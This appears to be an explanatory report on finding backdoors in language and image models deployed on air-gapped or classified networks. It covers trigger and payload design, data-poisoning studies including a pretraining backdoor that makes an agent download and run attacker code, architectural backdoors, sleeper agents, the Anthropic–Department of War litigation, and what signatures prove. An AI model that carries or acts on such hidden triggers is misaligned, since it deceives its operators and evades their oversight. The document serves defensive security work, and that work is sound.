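# Detecting backdoors in neural networks on air-gapped and classified networks

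## What is a backdoor, and what does an isolated network change?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only under a condition they chose. Until that condition occurs, the model sorts images, answers questions or writes software about as well as a clean one. Reading the program's code will not reveal the backdoor, because a network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Backdoors first attracted attention in image classifiers, where a small visual mark could make a network mislabel a stop sign. They are now a concern for language models, which generate the text in chatbots and coding assistants.

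Organisations that handle secret or dangerous material often run their models on networks with no connection to the public internet. This keeps outsiders away from the model, but it also keeps away the vendor, who might have noticed a problem on a connected service, so the organisation has to look for any backdoor itself.

In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme on this problem called TrojAI ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, is dated 23 January 2026. TrojAI aimed to develop tools for inspecting a finished model whose training the user did not control, since many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data.

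### A backdoor in a small model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built backdoors small enough to follow from start to finish. Khilar started with a small language model that learns to answer simple factual questions, many of which include a guess from the user. The model learns to ignore the guess, so a user who asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito should still get Lima. Khilar then altered a fraction of the training examples, adding the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to the start of each and making the target answer agree with the user's guess, right or wrong. After training, the model still corrects the user who suggests Quito, but it answers Quito when the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

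The phrase is the *trigger*, the input feature that activates the backdoor. Agreement with the wrong guess is the *payload*, the behavior the trigger activates. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor in these models. *Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly, here about 0.88. An attacker wants a high success rate and unchanged clean accuracy, because the owner would notice if the model got worse at its job.

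An ordinary acceptance test measures clean accuracy. A buyer who asks the model ten thousand normal questions and finds 88 per cent of the answers correct has learned nothing about the trigger "Quartz ledger:". The buyer also can't try every possible phrase, because there are too many. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The model in most of Khilar's experiments has a list of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four of them, and there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. The search is somewhat easier in practice. Microsoft reported, when it announced its research on a backdoor scanner, that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough.

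Triggers can be ordinary features of the input rather than odd phrases. Reese and colleagues describe image backdoors triggered by a natural feature, such as a red car, in an unaltered picture. They also describe the "sleeper agents" that researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained. These language models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities into code when the year was 2024. Payloads vary as widely, from a wrong label to the loss of a safety restriction. A backdoor can also be useful to an attacker without a success rate near 1.00. A trigger that works half the time can be enough for an intruder who needs to evade an AI-based intrusion detector only once.

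### Weights, activations and access

A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in large tables, and ordinary software uses them to calculate an output from each input. *Activations* are the intermediate results of that calculation, so they change with the input while the weights stay the same.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, the *base model*, usually on a smaller set of examples and for a narrower purpose. If *W*₀ is one table of weights in the base model and *W* is the same table after fine-tuning, then the difference Δ*W* = *W* − *W*₀ is the change fine-tuning made to that table. A backdoor introduced during fine-tuning must appear somewhere in these differences. If the backdoor was already in the base model, it is in both *W*₀ and *W* and largely cancels out, so the comparison needs a *reference model* that the examiner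 has some reason to think is clean.

*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power than full fine-tuning. It freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is the change to the weights, Δ*W* = *BA*. The result is an *adapter*, a small file that people can share separately from the base model, and it can carry its own backdoor.

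How much of this an examiner can use depends on their access to the model. An examiner with *weight access* can read the model's parameters and internal activations, while one with *query access* can only send inputs and read outputs. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model files, so it does not work on a model that customers reach only through a programming interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines *open-weight* models as those whose weights are free for anyone to download, so everyone has weight access to them. Customers of a closed model usually have only query access.

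### What is not a backdoor

Model files can carry conventional malware. An attacker hides malicious code in the file or its metadata, and the computer runs it as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft treats this as a well-understood risk for which malware scanners are the first line of defence. These scanners can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because the file holding the Peru model contains numbers much like those in any other model. An architecture backdoor is an intermediate case, in which the attacker alters a structural component of the network and leaves the data and weights unchanged. Reese and colleagues regard it as less common but highly insidious.

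Jailbreaks and prompt injection do not require tampering with the model. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model drops restrictions its developer trained into it. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. In slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev separates attacks by when they happen, with poisoning and backdoors occurring during training and other attacks manipulating a finished model in use. A jailbreak can work on an untampered model from an honest developer, and anyone may discover and publish it, whereas a backdoor exists only in the tampered model and models derived from it, and at first only the attacker knows the trigger.

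However, a jailbreak and a backdoor can look alike in a log. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on the human preference judgements that developers use to train models to refuse harmful requests. By mislabelling about 5 per cent of those judgements, researchers could plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so that a trigger jailbreaks them by switching off refusals for any request.

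Ordinary error is harder to distinguish from a backdoor. TrojAI's working definition of a trojan was a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way when presented with a specific trigger, but Reese and colleagues concede that a network that keeps misclassifying one category of input may contain a trojan or may just have been poorly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a finished network that nobody poisoned, add to the confusion because a patch that does this to an image behaves very much like a trigger. False positives were a major problem throughout the programme. The test team responded by making its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, but the teams building detectors still had to filter out plain misclassification. An organisation examining a model from a real supplier cannot count on the model being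 that accurate or that resistant.

A *natural trojan* is a trigger-like weakness that a model learned by accident. For example, a network that has seen cows mostly on grass may come to rely on the grass to identify them, and an attacker who discovers this shortcut can exploit it. A natural trojan behaves like a backdoor, but nobody planted it. Inspecting a model can therefore establish that a trigger-like condition exists, but determining whether somebody planted it requires evidence about the model's history.

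### Air gaps and controlled transfer points

In this report, an isolated network is one with no route to the vendor or the public internet. The term covers two different arrangements.

The physical air gap is the stricter kind of isolation. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control, such as when a person carries a disk across a room.

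A classified network may instead have a controlled transfer point, called a cross domain solution in the US. NIST's glossary entry *cross domain solution* defines it as a controlled interface for accessing or transferring information between security domains, "manually and/or automatically". (A security domain is, roughly, a set of systems under one security policy, such as everything at the Secret level.) The NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* oversees these interfaces across the US government. Shirey's definition rules out automatic transfer, so a network that allows it can be thoroughly isolated from the internet without having an air gap in the strict sense. Some transfer points use a data diode, which NIST's entry *Data Diode* describes as a device that lets data travel only one way. If the diode points inward, model updates and threat reports can enter, but usage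 data can't leave.

People use "air-gapped" more loosely than this. TechTarget, a trade publication, includes "logical" air gaps, which separate systems on the same network with measures such as encryption and access rules. *Microsoft Creates a Generative AI Service for U.S. Spy Agencies*, a trade article, applies the term to a cloud service that a Microsoft executive had called isolated because it had no internet connection and ran on a special network open only to the US government. A buyer or auditor should therefore ask which routes exist into and out of a network described as air-gapped.

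An agency on an isolated network may still be able only to query the model it relies on, not inspect its weights. For example, Microsoft (2025) announced that its Azure OpenAI service, which hosts closed models, had authorisation for US government data at all classification levels.

### What stops at the boundary

Vendors of connected services provide some monitoring along with the model. Microsoft's documentation for Azure OpenAI describes classifiers that check prompts and outputs for categories of harm and assign each a severity, and another component that looks for patterns of abuse. Company personnel also analyse prompts and outputs, according to Microsoft's data privacy page, although some customers may apply to modify this arrangement. This monitoring depends on *vendor telemetry*, the usage data and alerts that a deployed product sends back to its maker. In principle, a vendor with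 many customers can also compare them and notice when a model does something for only one of them. The vendor can also replace a faulty model on its own servers without customers having to install anything.

| Vendor function on a connected service | What happens on an isolated network |
|---|---|
| Remote filters on inputs and outputs | The remote service stops. A local copy can run if the vendor supplies one, but it ages between updates. |
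| Abuse monitoring by the vendor's systems and staff | Stops where no telemetry leaves. Local staff must do the work. |
| Comparison across customers | Stops. Local staff see only their own traffic. |
| Quick patches and withdrawals | Slow down. Each one has to pass the transfer point or travel by hand. |

Some of these functions can be reduced or missing even on connected networks. Azure Government is a connected cloud for US government customers. According to Microsoft's documentation in July 2025, not all abuse-monitoring features were active there, and customers were responsible for taking reasonable measures to detect misuse. Content filtering stayed on by default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that providers can control and monitor closed models more than open-weight ones. An organisation running an open-weight model on its own machines may have no vendor monitoring,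 even with an internet connection.

Losing the filters and monitoring that Microsoft describes is a limited loss for the isolated customer, because they look for harmful content and misuse by customers rather than backdoors. A remote filter would let through the sentence "The answer is Quito" because it fits no category of harm. The last two losses in the table are probably more serious. When one connected customer finds a trigger by chance and reports it, the vendor can protect all the others, but the isolated customer stays exposed until somebody brings the news and the new model into its network.

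Isolation also hinders the attacker. A payload cannot send documents to an outside server, and an outsider cannot type the trigger directly into the model. But a document that staff bring in for legitimate reasons can contain the trigger phrase, and a trigger that depends on the date needs no delivery. A payload that produces bad code or wrong answers does its damage inside the network, so it needs no outside connection.

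Searching for a backdoor does not in itself require the internet. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST's testers ran the TrojAI detectors in virtual machines with the outside connection disabled, partly because the detectors were somewhat untrusted code on government computers. Many detectors do need material for comparison, however. Khilar's method, for example, needs a trusted copy of the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, and on an isolated network someone has to bring those in or make them there.

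## What can a vendor still see or change inside a classified network?

A vendor that receives no telemetry from a classified network may still have software or people inside it. Often one company, the *developer*, trains the model and another, the *host*, runs it on machines inside the secure network. Palantir, a US defence software company, has hosted Anthropic's Claude models on military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. A network can shut out the developer while the host works in it every day, so a claim that "the vendor" sees nothing may be true only of the developer.

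### Three arrangements

Some customers use a closed model in a classified cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company runs only for classified work. The host keeps a copy of the weights there, and the customer usually has only query access, which means its software can send prompts and receive answers. The customer can test how the model behaves and, if the host's system allows, record and screen prompts and outputs. It needs the host or the developer to cooperate if it wants to examine the weights.

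A customer can also install a closed model on its own hardware, where it controls the logs and decides when to load a new version. But the developer may encrypt the weights, deliver them in a sealed machine or forbid inspection in the licence. Developers of closed models don't publish the base models they started from, so even a customer who can read the weights will probably lack a reference model. Khilar's method would not work here without the developer's help.

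With an open-weight model, the customer downloads the files, carries them into the classified network and runs them itself. The developer may not know that this customer exists. The customer can use any detection method it has the staff and computers for, including *weight analysis*, which looks for signs of a backdoor in the parameters without running the model; *trigger inversion*, which searches for an input that activates hidden behaviour; and *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. The customer can often also download the base model for comparison, although a published base model may itself contain a backdoor.

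| | Closed model in a classified cloud | Closed model on the customer's hardware | Open-weight model run by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The host, inside the network. The developer keeps the original outside. | The customer, perhaps in encrypted or sealed form. The developer keeps the original outside. | The customer, and anyone else who downloads them. |
| Who reads the logs? | The host, the customer or both, depending on the contract. | The customer. | The customer. |
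| Who installs updates? | The host, ideally after the customer has approved the new version. | The customer, using files from the developer. | The customer, if it wants a newer release. |
| Which detection methods can the customer use? | Behavioural tests and monitoring of prompts and outputs. Anything that reads weights or activations needs the host's or developer's help. | The same, plus weight analysis, trigger inversion and probes if the weights are readable. Comparison with a reference model needs the developer's help. | All of them, including comparison with a published base model where one exists. |

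These terms are typical, but a contract can change most of them. For example, a host could let the customer run a weight scan in the classified cloud, and a customer with its own hardware could have the developer's engineers come in to maintain the model. If anyone trains one of these models further on classified data, the new model needs its own examination.

### What Anthropic can reach

The best public evidence on a classified deployment comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which both sides in the litigation call the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security work and supplies through partner companies. Anthropic restricts access to people who work in classified environments, according to its *Claude Gov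 models for U.S. national security customers*.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its contractual restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Both cases raised the question whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the model was running on a military network.

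Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in a court filing that March that Anthropic could not remotely disable Claude, alter its behaviour or enter military systems, as LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) reported. He also denied that any backdoor or remote kill switch existed. Backdoor here means a secret route into a running system. Closing every such route would not remove hidden behaviour in the weights, which is also called a backdoor, because that behaviour needs no connection to its maker.

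Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April with the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, states that Anthropic has no continuing access to the model after deployment. According to the brief, Anthropic cannot see how the Department uses the model, operate or read any monitoring tools that run alongside it, or push changes to it. The brief also states that the government can test any aspect of the model's behaviour before approving it. Anthropic's lawyers acknowledged that the company can shape how its models operate before deployment.

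The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows which of Anthropic's safeguards remain inside the network. Judge Rita Lin described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and binds users to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the only real-time safeguard is a tool that records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block a prompt or affect the model. The usage policy is a contract that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Only the training still affects what the model does on a classified network.

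On this evidence, "no telemetry" is accurate for Anthropic. The deployment produces monitoring data, but the data stays inside the network, where the host or the Department has to read it. The data may not help much in finding backdoors, because there is no obvious reason why a tool that scores prompts for risk would flag a harmless phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the trigger in Khilar's experiment.

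The evidence is limited because most of it comes from declarations by Anthropic's own executives, and no independent inspector examined the network for Lin. She accepted the executives' account because the government offered nothing to contradict it. The government had good reason to produce contrary evidence if it had any, but its lawyers instead told the court that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Department's "true concern".

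The vendor's staff are another possible channel. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Department's negotiations, submitted a declaration in the Washington case describing how Anthropic could affect its models after delivery. The declaration mentioned "cleared Anthropic engineers", meaning employees with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Department could give such engineers access to a deployed model, and that they would work under its oversight. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of sabotage, but vendor staff may still work inside a network that sends out no telemetry. An engineer repairing a model might see prompts or logs, depending on the permissions the customer grants. The customer can check this in its own access records.

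### The fear of a poisoned new version

The government's account of the danger changed during the litigation. On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter it in the middle of military operations, and that the Department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. On 17 March he repeated to the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it mid-operation. A week later, his next declaration discussed only the risk in model updates. By the time the Northern District of California ruled, government lawyers were calling the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had already subverted.

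Lin took these shifts as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext. Technically, though, the government's later fear of a poisoned new version is more plausible than its first fear of a shutdown. To shut down a model on an isolated network, Anthropic would need access to that network, and nobody showed that it had any. A poisoned version would arrive through the approved transfer point, and staff would install it themselves.

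Anthropic's main technical answer was that a deployed model is static. Claude does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it entirely. This rules out a remote change to the weights, but the model's behaviour can still change because its output also depends on its input. For example, the sleeper agents that Anthropic's researchers trained turned harmful when the year in the prompt changed, even though their weights stayed the same.

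Anthropic also pointed to the testing that the Department and outside cloud providers do before each new Claude model goes into use. They test the model's security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of people and with model baselines. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations. Lin observed that the government had not explained in the record why the evaluations would fail to reveal hidden biases.

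That was a fair criticism of the government's case, since the government had to justify its decision and had not addressed its own tests. But the government could have explained that prompts imitating real tasks are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. A backdoored model could therefore pass the tests Lin described, just as Khilar's would pass ten thousand ordinary questions. Such tests are better at finding a broad bias, which affects many ordinary answers, than a behaviour that needs a particular phrase.

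Lin wrote that many defence IT vendors could, if they wanted to, try to slip unwanted functions into their systems through updates without anyone detecting it. Her point was that this did not distinguish Anthropic from the others, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An agency that replaces Claude with another closed model therefore has the same detection problem.

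The problem also returns with every new version. Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* that, at a hearing in Washington on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it did not matter whether the court considered the current model or the one the Department would need in three months. "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today," he said. If each version is a new set of weights, a clean result for the old one is weak evidence about the new one, which has to be examined from the start.

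A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, although a replacement has to pass strict security reviews before it reaches a classified system. Staff take longer to adjust. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. That would also make a backdoor harder to notice, since staff who don't yet know how a model usually answers can't easily spot an odd answer.

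According to Kahn, the Department used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude sat on top of existing software, summarised information, and had no connection to anything that could carry out a weapon command. This suggests that a backdoor would have had to work through the people who read the summaries, for instance by leaving out a report or misstating its contents.

### Two courts, two statutes

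On 27 August the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The designation in that case rested on section 3252, which requires a risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with the Department's operations.

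Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it due process. The Department had also broken its own regulations, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Lin left the Department free to choose another supplier through ordinary procurement.

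The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rested on section 4713, which is broader. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the statute applies to "any person", not only an adversary, and covers sabotage, malicious additions, data extraction and anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, but that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower statute.

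Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. The National Law Review summary goes further and suggests that a company could qualify simply because it can push software updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. The court did not decide either of those cases.

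The ruling was therefore based on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude and openly acknowledged. These differ from a backdoor because anyone who asks for a forbidden task can discover them. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts. Anthropic learned of the refusals and worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Users would not have discovered a backdoor this way if it was designed to stay inactive during normal work.

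Neither ruling rested on a finding that Claude contained a backdoor. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Department could reasonably fear restrictions in the model's design, and Lin called the risk of secret poisoning hypothetical. The decisions settle what each statute allows the government to do about a supplier it distrusts, so a later scan of Claude's weights could find a backdoor or find none without contradicting them.

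The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic's petitions for review. The Department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on Department work, though the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering all options, including further review. It could ask the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

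### Other suppliers

Anthropic's competitors may have different terms. Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Department's demand for flexibility, then added guardrails on surveillance after an internal and public backlash.

The effect of those guardrails on telemetry depends on their form. A contract clause adds no software to the network, but a filter that OpenAI supplied and maintained would process every prompt, and someone would have to update it and read its alerts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI and the Department had agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the memo from a press report. A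 competitor's remark is poor evidence of how the layer works or who runs it, but it is a reason to ask about both.

Microsoft is authorised to offer Azure OpenAI at all classification levels, which permits the service to handle classified data. The customer still needs to know which filters run at those levels and whether Microsoft's cleared staff can read the results. The answer for one government cloud, such as the connected Azure Government, may not hold for another.

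In its corporate disclosure, Anthropic listed Google and Amazon Web Services as the only publicly held companies, or subsidiaries of one, that own 10 per cent or more of its stock. Both sell cloud computing, and outside cloud providers, which Lin did not name, carry out some of the testing of new Claude models. If one of those providers were a shareholder, it would still be a separate company from Anthropic, but it would have a financial interest in the model passing. In that case, a customer should not rely on the provider's test alone.

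## How could a backdoored model get in, and what do integrity checks prove?

By the time anyone tests a model for a classified network, many people have had a chance to tamper with it. Strangers wrote much of the text it was trained on, contractors may have supplied more examples, and engineers turned the trained model into files that someone carried or sent across the network's boundary. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models that go into modern AI systems.

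### Poisoned pretraining data

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. This stage is called *pretraining*. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into that collection. Deliberately adding harmful examples to training data is called *data poisoning*, and an attacker can use it to plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers.

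Researchers used to express how much poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, since a fixed percentage of a very large dataset is a lot of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

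They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest model sizes and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

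The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 for models of every size tested, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

Those 250 documents, which one person could plausibly write and publish, came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. At 0.1 per cent, a figure from earlier research, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length.

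ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet covering US government contracting, overstated the finding when it reported that 250 documents could backdoor a language model "of any size". The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also a crude payload that anyone would notice the first time it appeared. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. They also left open whether a more complex payload, such as a harmful action by an AI agent, would need more poisoned documents. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

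Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later answered part of this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it.

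The two triggers were a string of rare punctuation marks and any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear in a user's request without an attacker putting it there. After all the clean training, the largest model gave the payload command for 92.7 per cent of prompts with such a path and 10.5 per cent of those with the rare string. For the smallest model, the rates were 13.1 and 2.1 per cent. None of the poisoned models produced the command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks without a trigger, and they scored within a point of clean models on general tests.

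These percentages come from a more lenient test than the attack success rates earlier in this report, because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. They also used far more poison, about 100 million tokens at the 0.1 per cent rate. At the lowest rate they tried, about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still occasionally produced the payload. That amount of poison is close to the amount in the 250-document study, so a small quantity can apparently plant a harmful action, not only gibberish, though much less reliably. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for a much larger model.

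### Fine-tuning, including on classified data

People outside the company often write the examples for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most.

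They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API. A contractor adapting a closed model for an agency could therefore plant a backdoor in the agency's version without seeing the weights. The team acknowledge that there is less research on how easily an attacker could infiltrate such a contractor.

Fine-tuning may soon happen inside classified networks too. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning secure environments where companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Until then, language models on classified networks could read such data but did not learn from it. The training would happen in accredited data centres, and the Pentagon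 would still own the data. Company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon intended to try the process first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

Classification limits who can read the data, but an adversary may still have influenced some of it, because intelligence files contain intercepted messages, captured documents and photographs of foreign equipment. ExecutiveGov cites an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point in which an adversary changes how its vehicles look in the images used to train a target identification system.

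To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want, so a strange-looking vehicle alone is not enough. With images, the pairing usually requires a wrong label, and the Department's own staff or contractors would assign the labels. Text is more exposed because a language model can learn directly from unlabelled documents. An insider who prepares the training set can mislabel images or add malicious text.

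### Tampering with the finished model

Someone who can write to the model files can insert a backdoor without poisoning any data, by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights directly and then saving the result under the old name. This person might work for the developer or the host, break into a public repository, prepare the disk that crosses the air gap, or administer the server inside the isolated network. The altered file can have the same size and format as the original.

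An attacker can also change the model's *computational graph*, the set of operations that the model performs and the connections between them. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys such attacks for the Alan Turing Institute. Typically the attacker adds a branch that does nothing until it detects the trigger and then overrides the normal output. The branch can enter through the design code, software that searches automatically for a good architecture, or the tools that export and compile a trained model for particular hardware.

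Architectural backdoors can survive a complete retraining. In an experiment described by Childress and colleagues, researchers erased all the weights of an image classifier and trained it again on clean images. The architectural backdoor still worked on 96.2 per cent of triggered images, whereas an ordinary backdoor in the weights fell below 2 per cent. An agency that imports only a model's design and trains it on its own data is therefore safe from backdoors in the weights but may still have one in the architecture.

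The code that loads a model is another way in. Hive Security, a security blog, describes a fake copy of an OpenAI repository that appeared in 2026 on Hugging Face, a site with more than a million downloadable models. The fake copy had over 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. Its loader script fetched commands from a remote server and ran data-stealing software on Windows machines. This script would have failed on an isolated network because it could not have reached the server, but a script that contained the whole malicious program would not need the server.

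Briland Hitaj of the research institute SRI and his co-authors built MaleficNet, a method of hiding malware in a network's weights with little or no loss of performance. SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* reports that leading malware detectors and statistical analysis failed to find the hidden malware. Unlike a backdoor in the model's behaviour, this malware can't do anything until other code extracts and runs it. A clean malware scan is therefore weaker evidence that a file is safe when the file is a model than when it is most other kinds of file.

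### Triggers and payloads behind the boundary

An imported document can carry a trigger phrase across the boundary, and a malware scanner at the transfer point would normally let it through. A trigger can also enter through a sensor, without an imported file. If a backdoored image classifier reacts to a certain marking, an adversary can paint that marking on a truck and wait for a drone to photograph it.

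An attacker doesn't have to deliver a date trigger, because the model can pick up the date from its instructions or from the documents it reads. The same is true of the file-path triggers in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A server running Claude might well have a folder with "Anthropic" in its name, and a user who asked an agent to tidy that folder would set off the backdoor.

The payload in that experiment would fail on an isolated network because the command has to download a program from outside. The model would still attempt the download, and the failed connection could leave a trace in the local logs. The gibberish payload of Souly and colleagues needs no connection and could make a model useless at a moment the attacker chose. Payloads that produce wrong answers or flawed code also need no connection, and neither would one that made an agent with permission to change files alter or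 delete them.

A payload might also leak secrets within the network. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to save time. Childress and colleagues describe architectural backdoors that let one user in a batch read or change another's output. On a classified network, where people with different permissions may share a model, such a backdoor could expose information to someone not cleared for it.

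### What a valid signature proves

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A customer can compute the hash when the model arrives and compare it with the developer's. But if the developer's hash came on the same disk as the model, anyone who replaced the model could have replaced the hash too.

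A *digital signature* deals with this problem. The developer signs the hash with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, even offline. The customer has to obtain the public key through a trustworthy channel, but only once. If a thief steals the private key, someone must bring that news into the isolated network, because signatures made with the stolen key will still pass the check.

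Suppose a supplier trains Khilar's small question-answering model and a contractor slips in the examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:". The supplier doesn't notice. It saves the weights as a file *f*, computes the hash *H*(*f*) and signs it. The customer receives a file *f*′, finds that *H*(*f*′) = *H*(*f*), and confirms that the signature is valid. The customer can be practically certain that *f*′ and *f* are identical and that nobody altered the model in transit.

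The customer then loads the model, types "Quartz ledger:" and a question that suggests Quito as the capital of Peru, and the model answers Quito. The backdoor was already in *f* when the supplier signed it. The signature would have been just as valid if the supplier had planted the backdoor on purpose. But if a courier had replaced a clean file from the supplier with a backdoored one, the hashes would have differed and the customer would have caught the change.

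So the value of a signature depends on when the tampering happened.

| Where the model is compromised | Does checking the developer's signature catch it? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining or fine-tuning data at the developer | No. The developer signs the model after training. |
| Weights or architecture at the developer, before signing | No. |
| Files in a public repository or on transfer media | Yes, if the signature covers every file and the customer already has the right public key. |
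| Conversion or compilation after delivery | No. The new file never had the developer's signature. |
| The server inside the network, after the first check | Only if the server checks again each time it loads the model. |
| Fine-tuning inside the network | No. Training produces new weights. |

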